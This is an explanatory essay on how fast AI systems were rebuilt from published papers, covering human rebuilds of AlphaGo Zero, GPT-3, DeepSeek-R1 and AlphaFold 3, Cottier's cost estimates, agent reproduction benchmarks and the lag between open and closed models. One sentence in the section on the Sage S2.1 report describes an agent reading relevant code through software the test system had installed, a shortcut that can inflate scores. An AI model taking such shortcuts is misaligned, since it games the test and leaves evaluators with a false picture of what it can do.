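A model may have seen the answer during training, and blocking a website during the test doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. The original code for almost all the PaperBench papers is online, and so are the speedrunning records. Starace and colleagues thought that exposure during training had probably not affected the models of early 2025, because the papers were so recent, but warned that it might affect later ones.

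*RECLAIM* reduces this risk for the papers without released code, since there was no official program to memorise. But agents may have done better on the other papers partly from memory, which complicates the comparison between the groups. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports a more direct check, in which agents could rarely identify a study from its anonymised code and data. This suggests that they were not simply recalling the study, though they could still have seen parts of it.

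Developers have also begun to train models on such tasks. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, lists research reproduction among the model's training tasks, which draw on a pool of 2,960 papers. While building training tasks for coding, the team found an agent reading relevant code through software that the test system had installed. High scores may therefore reflect practice on similar tasks or an unnoticed shortcut, as well as a general ability to build from descriptions.

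All the tests are far smaller than the human rebuilds. The largest budget in *RECLAIM* is 96 hours on one H100. At 400 trillion operations a second, that allows about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. The agents didn't have to assemble hundreds of billions of tokens of text or keep a thousand GPUs working for two months. In 48 attempts with the largest budget, they used only 6.2% of it and reproduced one result.

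## Time, compute and outside help compared across the rebuilds

The table lists the main human rebuilds. The compute column covers only the main training run, and its units vary because the Go projects reported chips and days rather than total operations.

| Original | Rebuild | Date and time since the paper | How close it came | Compute | Needed besides the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | Leela Zero | April 2018, 5½ months | Beat strong professionals | Home computers of about 500 volunteers | Volunteers, an experienced Go programmer |
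| | ELF OpenGo prototype | May 2018, 6½ months | Beat top professionals 20–0 | About 77 GPU-years | Facebook's GPUs, experienced staff, the AlphaZero preprint |
| | Minigo | By 2019 | About even with Leela Zero and ELF | 22 TPU-years | Google's chips, an earlier Go program |
| | KataGo | By 2020 | Beat ELF | 1.4 GPU-years | Ideas and settings from the earlier rebuilds, an employer's GPUs |
| AlphaZero (December 2017) | Leela Chess Zero | December 2018, 12 months | Similar results against Stockfish 8, but with more computing | Volunteers' computers | Leela Zero's code; answers from an author came later |
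| GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022, 20 months | As good as expected for a ninth of GPT-3's size | 0.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 96 donated GPUs, free software |
| | OPT-175B | May 2022, 23 months | Close to GPT-3 on average | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | About 1,000 GPUs, experienced staff, Nvidia's code and settings, parts of the Pile |
| | BLOOM | July 2022, 26 months | Same size, weaker in English | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | A public supercomputer, help from the authors of the software |
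| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | TinyZero | 4 days | Same effect on one puzzle | Two GPUs, about $30 | Qwen's weights, free software |
| | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 3 to 14 weeks | Matched DeepSeek's own run on a 32-billion-parameter model | Not stated | Qwen's weights, shared problem sets |
| | Open R1 | 18 weeks | Finished one of three planned steps | One server with eight GPUs | R1's own solutions, Qwen's weights |

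No group worked from the paper alone. The Go programmers mostly built on their own older programs, while the groups working on R1 downloaded a finished base model and so skipped the most expensive part of the job. That explains much of the drop from 23 months to a few weeks.

The time between a paper and its reconstruction is also a poor measure of how hard the work was. Of Meta's 23 months, about 16 passed before the OPT project began. The work took about three months, and Meta published the results almost four months after training ended. Facebook's Go team waited at least two months to start and then needed at most four.

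### Cottier's study of models like GPT-3

In a 2022 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier examined how models like GPT-3 spread. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it used all its parameters for every token, learned by predicting text, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train on a reasonable amount of data. By 1 September 2022 he had found 13 such models. GPT-NeoX-20B fell just short by his estimate. He also wrote nine detailed case studies, for which he read the papers, counted the people credited with building each model and questioned some of the developers.

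Meta, with OPT, was the first group to openly attempt to replicate GPT-3 and succeed. DeepMind had a better model much sooner. It finished training the 280-billion-parameter Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and Cottier is 90% confident that nobody else had a model that good earlier. But DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before the paper appeared, and it was not trying to copy GPT-3. Cottier says the same of nine of the models that came before OPT. Their builders changed the design, the size or the language, and none of them made the weights widely available.

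He also compared what GPT-3 and OPT took to build:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The figures in brackets are ranges that Cottier is 90% confident contain the true value, based on his judgment rather than a statistical sample. For most costs, the range runs from about 0.4 to 2.7 times his central estimate. He calculated the cost of a final run by multiplying the chip-hours needed for training by a price per hour. For the total, he assumed that a project uses about three times as much computing as its final run, with a range of two to five.

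Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better chips. OpenAI's V100s can do at most 125 trillion operations a second and Meta's A100s 312 trillion, yet the two cost about the same to rent. Meta also reported running its chips at 47% of their top speed, compared with 21% for GPT-3:

(312 × 47%) / (125 × 21%) ≈ 5.6

Cottier cautions that developers may not all measure this percentage in the same way.

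Meta's logbook allows a rough check of Cottier's figures for OPT. The engineers put the cost of idle machines at $2,500 an hour. At that rate, the 34 days of computing that the final run strictly required would cost $2.0 million, close to his estimate for the run. The run lasted 63 days, which would cost $3.8 million, so his estimate leaves out most of the cost of the interruptions. His 78 days for the whole project look too short, since about a month of false starts came before the final run. Three months at the same rate would cost about $5.5 million, close to his figure for the total.

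### Trading skill for money

Cottier also estimated how far a larger budget can make up for a less experienced team. His model is a single formula:

budget = *K* × *Q* × *p* × *D* / *U*

- *Q* is the training compute of the final run, and *p* is the rental price of one operation at a chip's top speed. For GPT-3's compute on A100s, *Q* × *p* is about $820,000.
- *K* is the project's total computing divided by that of its final run. Teams that make fewer mistakes have a lower *K*.
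- *U* is the share of the chips' top speed that the team achieves.
- *D* is the share of the full rental price that the team pays. Cottier assumes 0.3 for an organisation that owns its chips and 0.63 for one that rents them for a year.

His three examples give these budgets for a model equivalent to GPT-3:

| Team | *K* | *U* | *D* | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI laboratory | 2 | 50% | 0.3 | $1.0 million |
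| Start-up with several experienced engineers | 4 | 40% | 0.35 | $2.9 million |
| Four people with two years' experience between them | 5 | 30% | 0.63 | $8.6 million |

He rounds these up in his conclusions. He thinks only a leading laboratory could have produced such a model by May 2022 with about $2 million ($0.5–5 million), but four people with modest experience could have done it with $10 million ($3–30 million). He is 70% confident that this is roughly right.

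The small team in the last row pays almost nine times as much as the leading laboratory. Having to rent its chips accounts for a factor of 2.1, and skill accounts for the remaining factor of about four.

EleutherAI doesn't fit the pattern well. Its volunteers ran their chips at 37.5% of top speed, and testing and evaluation took half as much computing as the training run, so their *K* was 1.5. With those values and a year's rental, the formula gives $2.1 million, about what Cottier expects of the best laboratories. Stella Biderman, one of the main developers, told him that the group had already trained several smaller models and had "probably got a bit lucky". GPT-NeoX-20B was also much smaller than GPT-3, and a team's *K* could well rise with the size of its model.

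### What held the rebuilders back

Cottier thinks compute was the main obstacle. He estimates that it made up 87% (64–98%) of what developers of GPT-3-like models spent on compute and salaries combined. He is 85% confident that every such model known by 2022 came from an AI company with more than $10 million or from a partnership with one. EleutherAI's history supports his view, since the group had software for a model of GPT-3's size but no hardware to run it on.

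But how much compute a rebuild needs depends on what the builders know. KataGo beat ELF with about a fiftieth of the compute. Cottier himself calculated from DeepMind's formula for the loss that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should match GPT-3 with a third of the compute. Meta's LLaMA-13B, which was close to that recipe, later did match GPT-3, so EleutherAI's donated GPUs would have been enough. Compute also affected the dates less than one might expect. Leela Zero's volunteers and Facebook, which used 2,000 GPUs, produced programs that beat professionals within about a month of each other, although Facebook's was much stronger and its team had started later.

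Skill is harder to assess, because the groups with the most chips also had experienced people. The table has no group of newcomers with a thousand GPUs, which would separate the two factors. EleutherAI comes closest to the opposite case, a capable group without chips. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, estimated a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill to replicate GPT-3. At one point, Cottier is 65% confident that the team would have succeeded by February 2022 with enough compute. Elsewhere he suspects that Black was too optimistic and says only that success was more than 20% likely.

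Biderman also told Cottier that the group had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff. EleutherAI's paper on the model reports no technical help from OpenAI. Nobody has said what the volunteers learned from these conversations, so they may have picked up only general advice. Still, the group had more contact with the original builders than its publications suggest, so its work is weaker evidence against Collins's view that people pass on know-how through personal contact.

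Missing details seem to have delayed the rebuilds by weeks or months, and often made them less efficient. They don't seem to have been the main obstacle, because groups with both chips and skill mostly weren't stuck for long. Meta's whole project took about three months, including a month of false starts. ByteDance's team found a way to close the 17-point gap left by the R1 paper within about two months of the paper's release. Leela Chess Zero trained with the wrong settings for much longer, but it kept getting stronger.

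The rebuilds might have cost much more if others had not already filled many of the gaps. Nvidia, for example, released Megatron-LM and later a detailed paper on how to use it at large scale. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which each published tool, dataset or smaller model makes the next copy easier to build, even when the original developer releases nothing more.

The remaining explanation is attention. People have to know that a system works and think it worth copying. Meta waited 16 months before starting, apparently more from lack of interest than lack of means, although its researchers were also gaining experience with smaller models. Cottier makes a similar argument about Google, which probably had the resources for a model like GPT-3 in 2020 but finished PaLM only about 18 months after the paper. DeepMind, which was already interested in scaling, took seven months. He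 estimates that GPT-3 brought forward both companies' work by six months (range 1 to 18). He also thinks the paper itself attracted less excitement than the demonstrations people posted after trying the model through OpenAI's paid service.

Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's success persuades others to put effort into the same problem. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. The two groups' papers came out on the same day in July 2021. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. DeepSeek's R1 is a stronger example, since it caught up with OpenAI's o1 in 130 days without any paper on OpenAI's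 method.

EleutherAI started five weeks after the GPT-3 paper but never built a model as large as GPT-3, so attention alone was not enough. Epoch AI also doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute, partly because the company with more compute can copy ideas too. A mixture of these accounts fits the table best. Attention largely determined when a group began, and compute largely determined how large a system it could build. Skill and details missing from the published descriptions affected how long the work took once it began.

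### AlphaFold 3 as an outside check

AlphaFold 3 followed much the same pattern. DeepMind published the program, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, in May 2024. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that Google withheld the code and weights until November and then allowed only non-commercial use. Drug companies wanted the program, and according to MIT News, the restrictions set off a race to build a version they could use. The first rebuild, HelixFold3, appeared in August. Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed on 20 November, about six months after the paper and too soon after Google's release for the code to have helped much. The MIT Jameel Clinic, where its developers worked, released the code, weights and training data and announced that Boltz-1 had reached AlphaFold 3's accuracy, but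 the 2026 comparison still finds AlphaFold 3 better at predicting protein structures. Another group, OpenFold, needed computing power worth millions of dollars and got help from drug companies that did not want to depend on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. A scientist quoted in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* blames the remaining differences on tricks and settings that AlphaFold 3's creators know but never wrote down. However, he is explaining his own side's shortfall, and nobody has tested how much those tricks contribute.

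### Weak points of the comparison

Eleven rebuilds of four systems are a small sample, and they are not independent. KataGo borrowed from Leela Zero, all three GPT-3 projects used Nvidia's code, and all three R1 projects used Qwen's weights. One good free package or base model can therefore make several groups look capable.

The groups also had different goals. TinyZero's four days and OPT's 23 months differ mainly because TinyZero's team wanted to show an effect on a puzzle, while OPT's team wanted a model of GPT-3's full size. The end dates also mark different events, since Leela Zero's is the month by which it had beaten strong professionals and OPT's is the month of publication. Measuring to the end of training instead would shorten OPT's time to 19 months.

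The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of information on failed rebuilds, which makes rebuilding look quicker and more reliable than it is. When Cottier asked Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, about other attempts to copy GPT-3, Leahy named two that Cottier had not heard of, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Russian bank Sber and a Japanese model half that size. Neither came close to GPT-3. Since Cottier needed an expert to point out even these published attempts, there were probably others that were never made public.

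Disappointing published results can also be hard to interpret. PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model with about 200 billion parameters, was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, far too few for its size. Cottier suggests that its developers may have run out of time or money, or met a technical problem they could not solve. These explanations would support different accounts of what limits a rebuild, and he found no evidence to choose between them.

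### How far open models trail closed ones

A more familiar measure is the lag between the best closed models, available only through their developers' services, and the best models with downloadable weights. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at three months, using an index that combines many tests. In a May 2026 update, it put the average since January at four months.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and looks for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule favours open models because a slightly lower score can still count as catching up. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. It also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on.

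The lag between open-weight models and the frontier varies by subject. On computer security, the British government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

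*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest overall figure. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. It grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so any single figure depends a good deal on the date of measurement.

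These lags are much shorter than the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT, but they do not measure how quickly people can rebuild a system from its description. They compare scores, which a developer can reach by any route, including methods that do not require a paper. For example, the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis describe a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others then work out what it did, with distillation speeding them up. Epoch AI guesses that training on a stronger model's outputs can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold.

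The lag also depends on business decisions. It starts when a company releases a closed model, which may be long after finishing its training, and ends when another company chooses to release the weights of a comparable model. If the developers of the best open models decided to keep their next ones private, the measured lag would grow even though they could still build the same systems.

An open model also does not necessarily come with enough information to build another. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none described its training data as fully as the standard definition of open-source AI requires. R1's weights, for example, were public from the first day, but Hugging Face has finished only the step of its reconstruction that relied on R1's answers.
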